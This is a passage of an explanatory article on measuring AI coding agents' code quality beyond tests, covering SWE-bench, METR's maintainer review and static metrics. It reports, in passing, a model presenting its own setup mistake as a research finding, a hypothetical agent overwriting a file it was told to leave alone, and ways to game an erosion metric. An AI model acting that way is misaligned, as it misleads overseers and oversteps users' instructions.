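# Measuring code quality and conversational coding in AI evaluation when tests are not enough

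## What a test suite measures and what it leaves out

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Developers, buyers and AI companies compare coding agents mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored automatically. Most benchmarks score the agent's code by running tests, which are short programs that call the code with known inputs and check the results. Tests take few resources to run, their results are repeatable, and people can use them without agreeing on what good code is.

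Tests also leave out most of what a developer notices when reading the code, such as whether it is clear, whether it suits the project and how hard the next change will be. They also don't record what it took to get the agent to produce the code. Evaluators can't observe these qualities as directly as a pass or a fail, so they have to measure proxies that stand in for them.

### How a test-based benchmark works

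Early coding benchmarks set short, self-contained problems, often a single function. Most benchmarks for agents now follow the pattern of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023), whose tasks come from real work on 12 popular open-source Python projects. The researchers started from about 90,000 pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes, called a patch, that a developer submits to a project for review. If the project's maintainers approve the patch, they merge it into the main code. The researchers kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue (typically a bug report or a feature request) and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of the patch, and kept a case only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

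For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not get the tests or the golden patch, the human-written patch that the project merged. The tests come in two sets. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should keep passing, so they catch damage to existing features; the median SWE-bench task has 51 of them. When the agent finishes, the evaluation software applies its patch and runs both sets. The task counts as resolved only if every required test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the official protocol as treating a partial fix the same as no patch. The benchmark's main metric is the resolve rate, the share of tasks resolved. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, reached 1.96%.

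In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each, to remove those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. A model's score on the subset became the standard number to report at launch. Later benchmarks have changed the tasks more than the scoring. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined the coding benchmarks in the launch reports of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Seven of the eight benchmarks they could analyse report a task pass rate, and only two of those seven also grade the code against written criteria.

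### Five qualities outside the score

Readability is how easily a person can tell what code does by reading it. Code is idiomatic if it is written the way experienced users of the language, library or project would write it. Readable code isn't always idiomatic. For example, a Python loop that counts through the positions of a list and prints the item at each one is easy to follow, but an experienced Python programmer would loop over the items directly.

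Design quality concerns how code divides its work into parts and how those parts fit the existing project. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) list some signs of it: developers reuse code instead of duplicating it, new abstractions follow the project's conventions, and the module dependency graph stays sound. Suppose an agent writes a date parser in flawless, idiomatic Python and puts it inside the code that handles web requests, although the project's shared utilities already include one. A reviewer would find no fault with any single line, but developers would now have to keep two parsers consistent.

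For maintainability there is an official definition. ISO (2023) divides product quality into nine characteristics in its standard ISO/IEC 25010, and maintainability is one of them. In the 2023 wording, which the software-architecture project arc42 reproduces, it is the capability that lets a product's intended maintainers modify it effectively and efficiently, whether to correct it, improve it or adapt it to new requirements. The reference page *Maintainability* breaks this down into five parts:

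- modularity: a change to one component has little effect on the others;
- reusability: a component can serve in more than one system;
- analysability: a maintainer can find what to change and judge what the change will affect;
- modifiability: a maintainer can make the change without introducing defects;
- testability: a maintainer can set test criteria and check whether the code meets them.

Maintainability depends on who the "intended maintainers" are, as well as on the code's readability, idiom and design. A cleanly layered service written in Haskell is well designed, but a team that inherits it and knows only Java will find it hard to maintain.

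Interaction quality is how well an agent works with a person over several turns, apart from whether the final code is correct. An agent may twice overwrite a file that the developer asked it to leave alone, yet still deliver a patch that the team can easily maintain. The similarly named "interaction capability" in the ISO standard refers to the exchange of information between a user and a product through the user interface, so the standard does not help with interaction quality in this sense.

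### Why the score cannot register them

The case against reading code quality from test results has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A test's verdict depends only on behaviour: what the program returns, prints, stores or raises when the test runs it.
2. Two programs that behave alike on every tested input therefore pass and fail the same tests, and get the same score.
3. Two such programs can still differ in readability, idiom, design or maintainability.
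4. So the score cannot reflect a property on which they differ.

Here is a function that works out a library's late fee in cents. The library charges nothing for the first three days, then 25 cents a day, up to ten dollars.

```python
GRACE_DAYS = 3
DAILY_FEE = 25
MAX_FEE = 1000

def late_fee(days_late):
    chargeable_days = max(0, days_late - GRACE_DAYS)
    return min(chargeable_days * DAILY_FEE, MAX_FEE)
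```

And here is another version of it.

```python
def late_fee(d):
    x = 0
    if d > 3:
        i = 3
        while i < d:
            if x + 25 <= 1000:
                x = x + 25
            i = i + 1
    return x
```

Both functions return 0 for two days, 50 for five days and 1000 for a hundred. They return the same value for every whole number of days, so no test that uses whole days can distinguish them. But most reviewers would accept the first and request changes to the second.

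In symbols, let $b(p,t)$ be what program $p$ does when test $t$ runs it, and let the score $s(p)$ be 1 if every result in the suite $T$ is acceptable and 0 otherwise. If $b(p,t) = b(q,t)$ for every $t$ in $T$, then $s(p) = s(q)$. If the programs differ in some quality $Q$, so that $Q(p) \neq Q(q)$, then no rule that computes $Q$ from $s$ can be right about both. Enlarging $T$ helps only with programs that behave differently on some possible test. The two fee functions always behave the same way, so even a perfect suite would give them the same score.

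This argument is about individual patches. Agents that resolve more tasks might still write better code on average, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) ran thirteen current models through several benchmarks and found that maintainability rose with capability. However, Kadam also cites an earlier study of C# tasks in which correctness and structural quality were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.075). Even if more capable models do write more maintainable code on average, that is of little use to a developer deciding whether to accept a single passing patch.

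Tests also miss differences in the conversation that produced the code. Suppose two sessions end in the same patch, but the developer made a single request in one and had to add nine corrections in the other, such as pointing out a wrong file or asking for a deleted comment to be restored. The sessions score the same because the tests run on the final state of the repository. Someone reading the code can still see an ugly function, but the corrections leave no trace in the patch. Only a record of the session would show them, and the standard SWE-bench set-up has no such record because the agent receives the issue and works alone.

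### Checks on structure, and failures that come later

The first premise does not hold for every automatic check, because many tools read source code without running it. A linter flags suspicious or non-standard constructions, and a dependency check can fail whenever, for example, the billing module imports from the web interface. Gorinova and colleagues use such checks in NS2, their system for coordinating coding agents, where strict linting and unit tests on the dependency graph pass or fail like any other test. A benchmark could add such checks to its hidden tests.

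A related reply is that bad structure eventually affects behaviour. Suppose the library raises its daily fee to 30 cents. In the first version of `late_fee`, a maintainer changes one constant. In the second, the maintainer replaces both 25s, and the function now returns 990 for a book that is a hundred days late, because the loop stops adding once the next step would exceed the cap. This did no harm while the fee was 25, which divides evenly into 1000. A test that expects 1000 passed for both versions before the change but fails for the second afterwards.

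Both replies are sound, and proxies are possible because poor structure can affect a program's text or what happens to it later. But the original score still doesn't measure structure. Somebody has to decide that a given linter rule indicates good structure, so the rule is a proxy for that judgement. The delayed failure appears only if the evaluator sets a second task that exposes it. If the fee had gone up to 50 cents, which divides evenly into 1000, both versions would have passed again.

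The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. Kadam describes experiments from the MaintainCoder project in which some systems of cooperating agents wrote code that had a high Maintainability Index, a formula based on program length and complexity counts, but lost correctness after a change in requirements. Evaluators have to check case by case how well a proxy tracks the quality it stands for (its construct validity).

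### Errors in the tests are a separate problem

Tests are often wrong about whether code behaves correctly, though everything so far has assumed they are right. If we treat a test suite as a detector of correct patches, a false positive is an incorrect patch that passes and a false negative is a correct patch that fails.

Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of false positives by Wang and colleagues, who compared patches that SWE-bench counted as resolved with the golden patches. Of the resolved patches, 7.8% failed tests written by the projects' own developers, and 29.6% behaved differently from the golden patch. The second figure is weaker evidence of error, since an issue can allow more than one correct behaviour. The first is partly due to SWE-bench limiting which tests it runs to save resources. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that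 the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still pass.

The best evidence on false negatives comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that were not in the issue. For example, one test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the golden patch introduced, so a correct solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. One pull request had fixed three problems in a single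 mathematical function, and the tests cover all three although the task description covers only one. Because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for a strong model, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark.

Tests that require a specific name do respond to structure in a way, but they reward agreement with the golden patch, regardless of how good the agent's chosen name is. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how that research group runs the benchmark, warns that a conceptually correct refactoring can fail because the agent renamed a method.

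Better tests can remove much of this error. DeepSWE has 113 tasks written from scratch, with tests written by hand to suit them, whereas SWE-Bench Pro takes its tests from the projects' history. Kadam reports that an independent judge disputed the verdict in 1.4% of runs on DeepSWE and 32.4% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro. A dispute does not prove an error, and the two rates do not separate false positives from false negatives, but the judge alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro supports this, since *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

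DeepSWE would still give both versions of `late_fee` full marks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail of test errors, hidden requirements and leaks. This would help readers judge how far to trust a score as a measure of correctness, but the score would still measure only correctness, so both versions would get full marks here too.

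### Why the limit became pressing

What tests leave out mattered little while models failed most tasks. If an agent resolves only 2% of issues, its failures are a more urgent problem than its variable names. By September 2026, models were passing most tasks. *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the independent tester Vals AI, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.00%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.20%. The difference between first and third place is four tasks out of 500. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

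OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark on February 23, 2026, partly because of the flawed tests and partly because of contamination, meaning that models' training data had included the tasks or their solutions. Every frontier model the company probed could reproduce the golden patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the project, Django, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

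The two findings cast doubt on a score of 97%. The audit's 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% of flawed tasks that Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025. OpenAI judged those 82 extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of those passes may come from good guesses about what a project's developers would do, but recall is the likelier explanation for many of them. The highest resolve rates had therefore partly stopped measuring even correctness.

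OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Frontier models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after the audit. Harder tasks with cleaner tests can widen the differences between models' scores somewhat for a while, but passing them still doesn't measure which of two working patches a maintainer would rather merge.

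## Asking maintainers whether they would merge the code

The simplest way to find out whether maintainers would merge a patch is to ask them. They already weigh readability, idiom, design and fit with the project when they review a pull request, so they can answer without anyone first defining good code. Researchers therefore usually treat expert review as the standard against which they check automated measures, such as static analysis (measuring code from its text without running it) and model judges (language models that grade code).

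Expert reviewers are inconsistent, though. In a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged. Anyone who uses expert review has to measure that inconsistency as well as the code.

### Setting up a review

Reviewers need to know the project, because an outside expert can tell whether a function is readable but may miss that it duplicates an existing helper or breaks a local convention. METR cold-emailed maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified and recruited four: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The four maintainers covered 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects and 95 of its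 500 tasks. Models passed the tests about as often on these 95 tasks as on the whole benchmark, so the sample was not unusually easy or hard.

The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For the main analysis, maintainers saw only patches that had passed the tests, and the researchers counted every other patch as a rejection. To check this shortcut, they also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed. Those patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid solution on only one of them. OpenAI's audit found unfair tests far more often, but it looked only at tasks that a strong model had struggled with. The shortcut may still have slightly understated how often maintainers would merge the agents' patches.

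Reviewers should not know who wrote a patch, because some will be harsher on a machine's code and others more forgiving. METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the repositories, restored to their state at the time of the issue, and told the maintainers only that humans had written some of them. Maintainers might still have guessed who wrote a patch, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer may remember a patch that the project merged. They also saw the same issue several times, since several models had attempted it, and the earlier attempts could have affected how they judged later ones. The researchers therefore split the work into waves, with each issue appearing at most once per wave, and compared acceptance across them. Acceptance hardly changed, rising 1.6 percentage points per wave with a standard error of 3.7.

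All reviewers should answer the same questions. METR's maintainers either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. They also rated the patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%, and their own confidence. The progress rating is useful because it distinguishes a patch that lacks a comment from one that uses the wrong algorithm, even if reviewers request changes to both. The maintainers also recorded how long the review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves.

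Conditions differed from ordinary review in two ways. The maintainers had no continuous integration (the automatic tests and linters that normally run on each pull request), although they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. They were also told to overlook missing tests, because nobody had properly prompted the agents to write any, and this favoured the agents.

### How the golden patches change the result

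The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 golden patches, without knowing that the golden patches were the versions their projects had merged. They accepted 32 of the 47 golden patches (68%). METR treats the rejections of golden patches as noise in the reviewing and reports each model's merge rate as a percentage of the golden patches' rate. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every golden patch passes the tests.

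Maintainers' merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores after the adjustment, and 34.9 points below before it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23%, or 34% after adjustment. METR says that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. The averages imply a share of about 40% after adjustment and 60% before.

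The adjustment rests on assumptions that are easier to see in symbols. Let $q$ be the share of a model's patches that deserve merging, $m$ the share that reviewers accept, and $g$ the share of golden patches that they accept. Dividing $m$ by $g$ recovers $q$ if three things hold:

- every golden patch deserves merging;
- reviewers accept deserving AI patches exactly as often as golden ones;
- reviewers never accept a patch that doesn't deserve it.

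In that case $m = gq$. But suppose reviewers also accept undeserving patches at a rate $f$. Then

$$m = gq + f(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{m-f}{g-f}.$$

With $m = 0.34$, $g = 0.68$ and $f = 0.10$, the share of deserving patches is 41%, but simply dividing $m$ by $g$ gives 50%. Lenient mistakes therefore make the adjusted score too high.

The adjusted scores are too low if maintainers recognised some golden patches and approved them without much scrutiny, because the 68% baseline would then be too high. If maintainers rejected old patches because the project has since raised its standards, those rejections are not noise, and the unadjusted figure is a better measure of whether the project would merge the agent's patch today.

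The baseline is also uncertain because 47 patches is a small sample. Its 95% interval is roughly 55% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that range and about 29 at the high end, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its existence.

METR also asked whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but the standard error is 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. METR calls the result weak.

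A further analysis converts both scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs to complete the tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Most SWE-bench tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths, so these estimates require a lot of extrapolation.

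### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

Maintainers who requested changes gave one of three main reasons. "Code quality" covered verbose code, bad style and departures from the project's standards. "Breaks other code" meant that the patch damaged something unrelated to the issue. "Core functionality" meant that the patch had bugs or did not resolve the issue.

The last two are false positives that better tests could catch. The merge gap therefore reflects both weak tests and poor code, and an evaluator who wants to measure code quality has to separate them. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, stresses that basic functional errors account for many of the rejections.

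The reasons for rejection also differed between models, which a single merge rate would hide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing patches. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of the rejected patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, although its test scores were similar to Claude Opus 4's.

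METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their code. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the complaints about style and project standards. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The Decoder reports that co-author Joel Becker expects even two- to tenfold gaps in performance to close quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. The size of the gap for current models is therefore an open question, which can't be settled by higher test scores alone.

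### An earlier study with stricter requirements

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 had made the same comparison on a smaller scale. The researchers took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis. Each task had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, or 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. The researchers then inspected 15 of its patches by hand, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

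They looked for five kinds of failure, and a patch could have several.

| Failure | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Linting, formatting or typing problems | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 2 of 4 |

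Failures other than those in core functionality were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed them. Only four patches passed, so this is weak evidence at most, but it fits the argument that test results carry little information about these qualities.

The researchers also estimated how long a person would need to make each patch mergeable. For patches that had passed the tests, the average estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original task took. Repair time complements a merge decision well because it gives credit for partial work. However, these figures are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code.

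The rise from no mergeable patches in 2025 to a substantial share in 2026 is not good evidence of progress, because the two reviews differed in several ways. The 2025 review counted missing tests as a failure, and all four passing patches failed on that point, whereas maintainers in the 2026 review ignored missing tests. The 2025 tasks were also much larger, with human patches averaging more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later sample. Finally, the 2025 researchers reviewed the code themselves, knew that an agent had written it, and had no golden baseline. Some human patches might also have failed the same five checks.

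### Hand grading of newer models

More recent expert grading covers stronger models, though less of it concerns code. Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work and scores the output against the standard it sets for employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and interactive data tools. Each model got one attempt, no help and roughly the context a new employee would get.

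In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score a model's output by the share of an employee's requirements it meets. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, but every task at that level would still have needed revision by a human employee or been rejected outright. The unmet requirements can also be the important ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output length limit that was too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An expert reading the whole piece of work will notice such a mistake, but a checklist of required parts could easily miss it.

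In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors of both models along with four others. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees. Most of Epoch's tasks are not programming, though, so the results provide little evidence about code.

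Szych and Schwerk (2026) asked developers to judge code in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, and their study shows how much the set-up matters. They had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each write a complete Python program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences. Developers reviewed one program from each model, using a five-point scale to rate their agreement with 14 statements about matters such as naming, the usefulness of comments and how easy the code would be to modify. They then chose the program they would prefer to work on.

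Six of the ten people chose Claude's program, four chose DeepSeek's and nobody chose GPT-4.1's. Yet DeepSeek's program passed five of the seven correctness tests and Claude's only two, and a static analysis tool found fewer problems in DeepSeek's. The authors suggest that developers may prefer better-structured code even when it is less correct. That is plausible, but ten people are too few to show it. If developers had no preference between the two programs, a split at least as uneven as six to four would occur about three-quarters of the time.

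The study also lacked two of the safeguards in METR's design. The reviewers knew that language models had written all the code, and they did not rate a human-written program for comparison, although one of the authors had written a reference solution for the tests. Including that solution in the survey could have shown whether lukewarm ratings reflected the models' code or the reviewers' rating habits.

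### When reviewers disagree

The rejected golden patches are the best available sign of how much experts disagree about whether to merge code. On average, METR's maintainers rated golden patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. So most of the rejections were close calls, and the maintainers often objected only to the last details. When the researchers counted any patch rated 80% or higher as acceptable, adjusted scores were still roughly half of the test scores, which suggests that fussiness about details does not explain the gap.

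The golden baseline cannot show why a reviewer rejected a merged patch. The reviewer may have different taste from the colleague who merged it, may have been careless that day, or may have found a real defect. A second, independent review would help distinguish these explanations. If rejections were pure chance, and every reviewer had a 68% chance of accepting each golden patch, two reviewers would agree on only about 56% of the patches, and the majority of a panel of three would accept 76%. If instead 32% of the patches had defects that any maintainer would spot, and reviewers accepted the rest, two reviewers would always agree, and the panel would still accept 68%.

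METR had only one maintainer review each patch. Even for scikit-learn, where it had two maintainers, it divided the patches between them at random. This makes it hard to separate a reviewer's taste from the project's standards. The gap between tests and merge decisions was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The larger gap for pytest may be due to stricter conventions, weaker tests or a strict reviewer.

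A better design would give two or more maintainers the same random subset of patches, perhaps a fifth of the total, and report how often they agree, along with a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Averages can hide disagreement. In Szych and Schwerk's survey, developers were sharply divided over whether DeepSeek's program was overengineered, but a middling average would have looked the same if most of them had been indifferent.

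### Cost, and standards that move

RAND, an American research institute, lists the cost and slowness of expert grading among the main obstacles to evaluating language models at scale. Reviewers are also hard to recruit. Szych and Schwerk's appeal for reviewers had more than 50,000 views in one developers' group, but their survey drew only ten responses. METR paid its reviewers but still covered only a quarter of the benchmark's projects, and it had them review only half of the golden patches to save time.

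Maintainer review also has to be repeated for every new model, because each review applies to only one patch, while a test suite can be reused. METR's study has 95 tasks per model, so to add a model that passes the tests on 97% of them, maintainers would have to read about 92 more patches. The comparison would still be coarse, because with merge rates near 50%, two models would have to differ by roughly 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, or somewhat less if the analysis compares them task by task. Evaluators can save effort by having maintainers write down their criteria once for others to apply, or by collecting votes from ordinary users, who are easier to find but may not know the project.

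Maintainers' standards can also change between rounds of review. METR warns that open-source projects may judge patches differently as agents write and review more of the code. Maintainers who receive many AI patches might become stricter, or they might relax some rules. In 2025, METR raised the possibility that documentation and formatting will matter less once agents do most of the maintenance, because agents work faster and hold more in short-term memory. It thought this somewhat unlikely, since such standards seem useful to anyone working on a large project.

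An evaluator who repeats a study can check for such drift by including the same human patches in every round. If maintainers accept 68% of them one year and 55% the next, part of any fall in the agents' merge rate probably comes from stricter reviewing. This method detects only changes in reviewing that affect all code alike. If maintainers become less tolerant of something common in AI-written code, such as long comments that restate each line, the agents' merge rate will fall while acceptance of the human patches stays the same.

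## Scoring code with static analysis

Static analysis avoids the cost of expert review and the drift in reviewers' standards. Scoring another model's patches costs almost nothing, and the same tool with the same rules will give a patch the same score years later. Developers have used static measures since the 1970s, and most are simple enough to calculate by hand.

### The standard measures on one function

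The code below repeats the version of `late_fee` that most reviewers would send back. Its comments show how much each line adds to two complexity counts.

```python
def late_fee(d):
    x = 0
    if d > 3:                      # cyclomatic +1, cognitive +1
        i = 3
        while i < d:               # cyclomatic +1, cognitive +2
            if x + 25 <= 1000:     # cyclomatic +1, cognitive +3
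                x = x + 25
            i = i + 1
    return x
```

Cyclomatic complexity (CC), which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly its decision points plus one. A function with three decision points, for example, has a CC of 4. McCabe wanted to find functions that are hard to test and maintain, and many developers treat a CC above 10 as a warning sign.

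Cognitive complexity is a later measure from the makers of SonarQube, a widely used analysis tool. It estimates how hard the control flow is to follow, so it penalizes nesting. An `if` or a loop adds one point, plus one for each level of nesting around it, so the code here scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Three `if` statements in a row would also have a CC of 4, but a cognitive complexity of only 3.

Halstead volume treats a program as a string of tokens. If the program has $N$ tokens in total and $n$ different ones, then

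$$V = N \log_2 n.$$

Halstead volume is the number of bits it takes to write a program down. Maurice Halstead meant it as a guide to the mental effort of writing or reading code. Tools differ on which tokens they count. If we count names, numbers, signs such as `=` and `+`, and the keywords `if`, `while` and `return`, the body of `late_fee` has 32 tokens of 16 kinds. It takes 4 bits to identify one of 16 kinds, so the volume is 32 × 4 = 128 bits.

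The Maintainability Index combines volume, CC and the number of lines, $L$. In its most common form,

$$MI = 171 - 5.2 \ln V - 0.23\,CC - 16.2 \ln L.$$

The maintainability index uses weights chosen to match engineers' ratings of real systems. For these nine lines, the index is 171 − 25.2 − 0.9 − 35.6 = 109.3. Some tools rescale it to a range of 0 to 100, so published values are not always comparable.

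Duplication is the share of lines that belong to copied blocks. It should predict how often a maintainer will have to make the same change in several places. According to *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller et al., 2026), SonarQube usually ignores blocks shorter than ten statements or 100 tokens. By that definition, `late_fee` contains no duplication, but the number 25 appears in it twice, and a maintainer had to change both when the fee rose.

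The last standard measure is a count of linter warnings. Because some warnings are false alarms, He et al. treat the total as an estimate of the work needed to review a project's possible problems. Pylint, a linter for Python, has an optional rule against unexplained numbers in comparisons. The rule flags the 3 and the 1000 in this function but neither of the 25s, because it checks only numbers that stand alone on one side of a comparison.

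The table compares this version with the one that uses named constants.

| Measure | With the loop | With named constants | Meant to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 1 | difficulty of testing and maintenance |
| Cognitive complexity | 6 | 0 | difficulty of following the control flow |
| Halstead volume | 128 | 86 | mental effort |
| Maintainability Index | 109 | 119 | engineers' ratings of maintainability |
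| Duplicated lines | 0% | 0% | repeated changes |

The version with named constants scores better on all the complexity measures and the index, and a reviewer would also prefer it. However, both versions score above 85 on the index, which conventionally counts as highly maintainable. None of these scores depends on the quality of the names. Renaming `chargeable_days` to `a`, `GRACE_DAYS` to `b` and so on would make the function much harder to read but leave every number in the table unchanged.

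### Size and project conventions

Most of these measures partly reflect code size. In the Maintainability Index, doubling the number of lines lowers the score by 11.2 points through the line term alone, the same drop as adding 49 decision points. The two versions of `late_fee` differ by 9.3 points, of which 6.6 come from the line count, 2.1 from volume and only 0.7 from CC.

Code can also be small because it does less. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human-written and AI-generated functions in Python, Java and C. The AI-generated code had roughly half as many lines and between a third and half of the Halstead volume. The paper attributes this to models leaving out error handling, edge cases, configuration and parameter checks. If that is right, a score that favors low volume partly rewards code for omitting them.

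Dividing cyclomatic complexity (CC) by length doesn't solve the problem and can reverse which function scores as simpler. Suppose a person's function has 100 lines and a CC of 20, while a model's has 50 lines and a CC of 12. The model's function is simpler in total but more complex per line (0.24 against 0.20). Kadam cites a study that found this pattern, in which models wrote shorter but more complicated code than the reference solutions.

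Project conventions also affect the scores. Code from a team that allows lines of 120 characters will trigger warnings under Pylint's default limit of 100, however consistent its style. The machine-learning library Transformers repeats code by design, with a separate implementation for each family of models. A duplication score counts that as a defect, although an agent that merged the copies would break the project's rules. Static scores are therefore easiest to interpret when every agent does the same tasks and no existing project influences the style.

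### How SlopCodeBench works

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents start from nothing and repeatedly extend their own code, so their early design decisions affect their later work. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its code from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out the design from the code.

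In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers exact and pattern-based text search in Python files, and the second adds JavaScript and C++. The third requires searches that match the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its program at the start will have to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth checkpoints.

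The specifications describe only a program's inputs and outputs. They don't prescribe functions or modules, because those would give away part of the design. An agent never sees the tests, and it strictly solves a checkpoint only if its program passes all of them, including those from earlier checkpoints. One early mistake can therefore make it fail every later checkpoint. The programs could be written in any language, but the researchers ran the benchmark only in Python.

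Besides the tests, the researchers compute two static scores. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in highly complex functions. To calculate it, they first give each function $f$ a mass that depends on its CC and its number of source lines:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}.$$

Erosion is then the mass of the functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions:

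$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}.$$

For example, a program might have three functions with CCs of 4, 6 and 14 and lengths of 16, 25 and 81 lines. Their masses are 4 × 4 = 16, 6 × 5 = 30 and 14 × 9 = 126. Only the third function exceeds the limit, so erosion is its share of the total mass, 126 ÷ 172 = 0.73.

Now suppose a developer splits the largest function into two, with CCs of 8 and 7. No function exceeds 10 any more, so erosion falls to 0 whether or not the split makes the code easier to maintain. If the original function did two separate jobs, such as reading a file and then checking its contents, the split is an improvement, because a maintainer can change one without reading the other. But if the developer cut it at an arbitrary point and passes six variables from one half to the other, a maintainer still has to read both halves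 and also has to keep track of the variables.

An agent can also lower erosion without changing the complex function. Adding twenty trivial functions, each four lines long with a CC of 1, would add a mass of 40 to the original program and reduce its erosion from 0.73 to 0.59. Erosion also doesn't distinguish between small functions, so both versions of `late_fee` score 0.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are either wasteful or copied:

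$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines flagged by a rule or belonging to a clone}}{\text{all lines of code}}.$$

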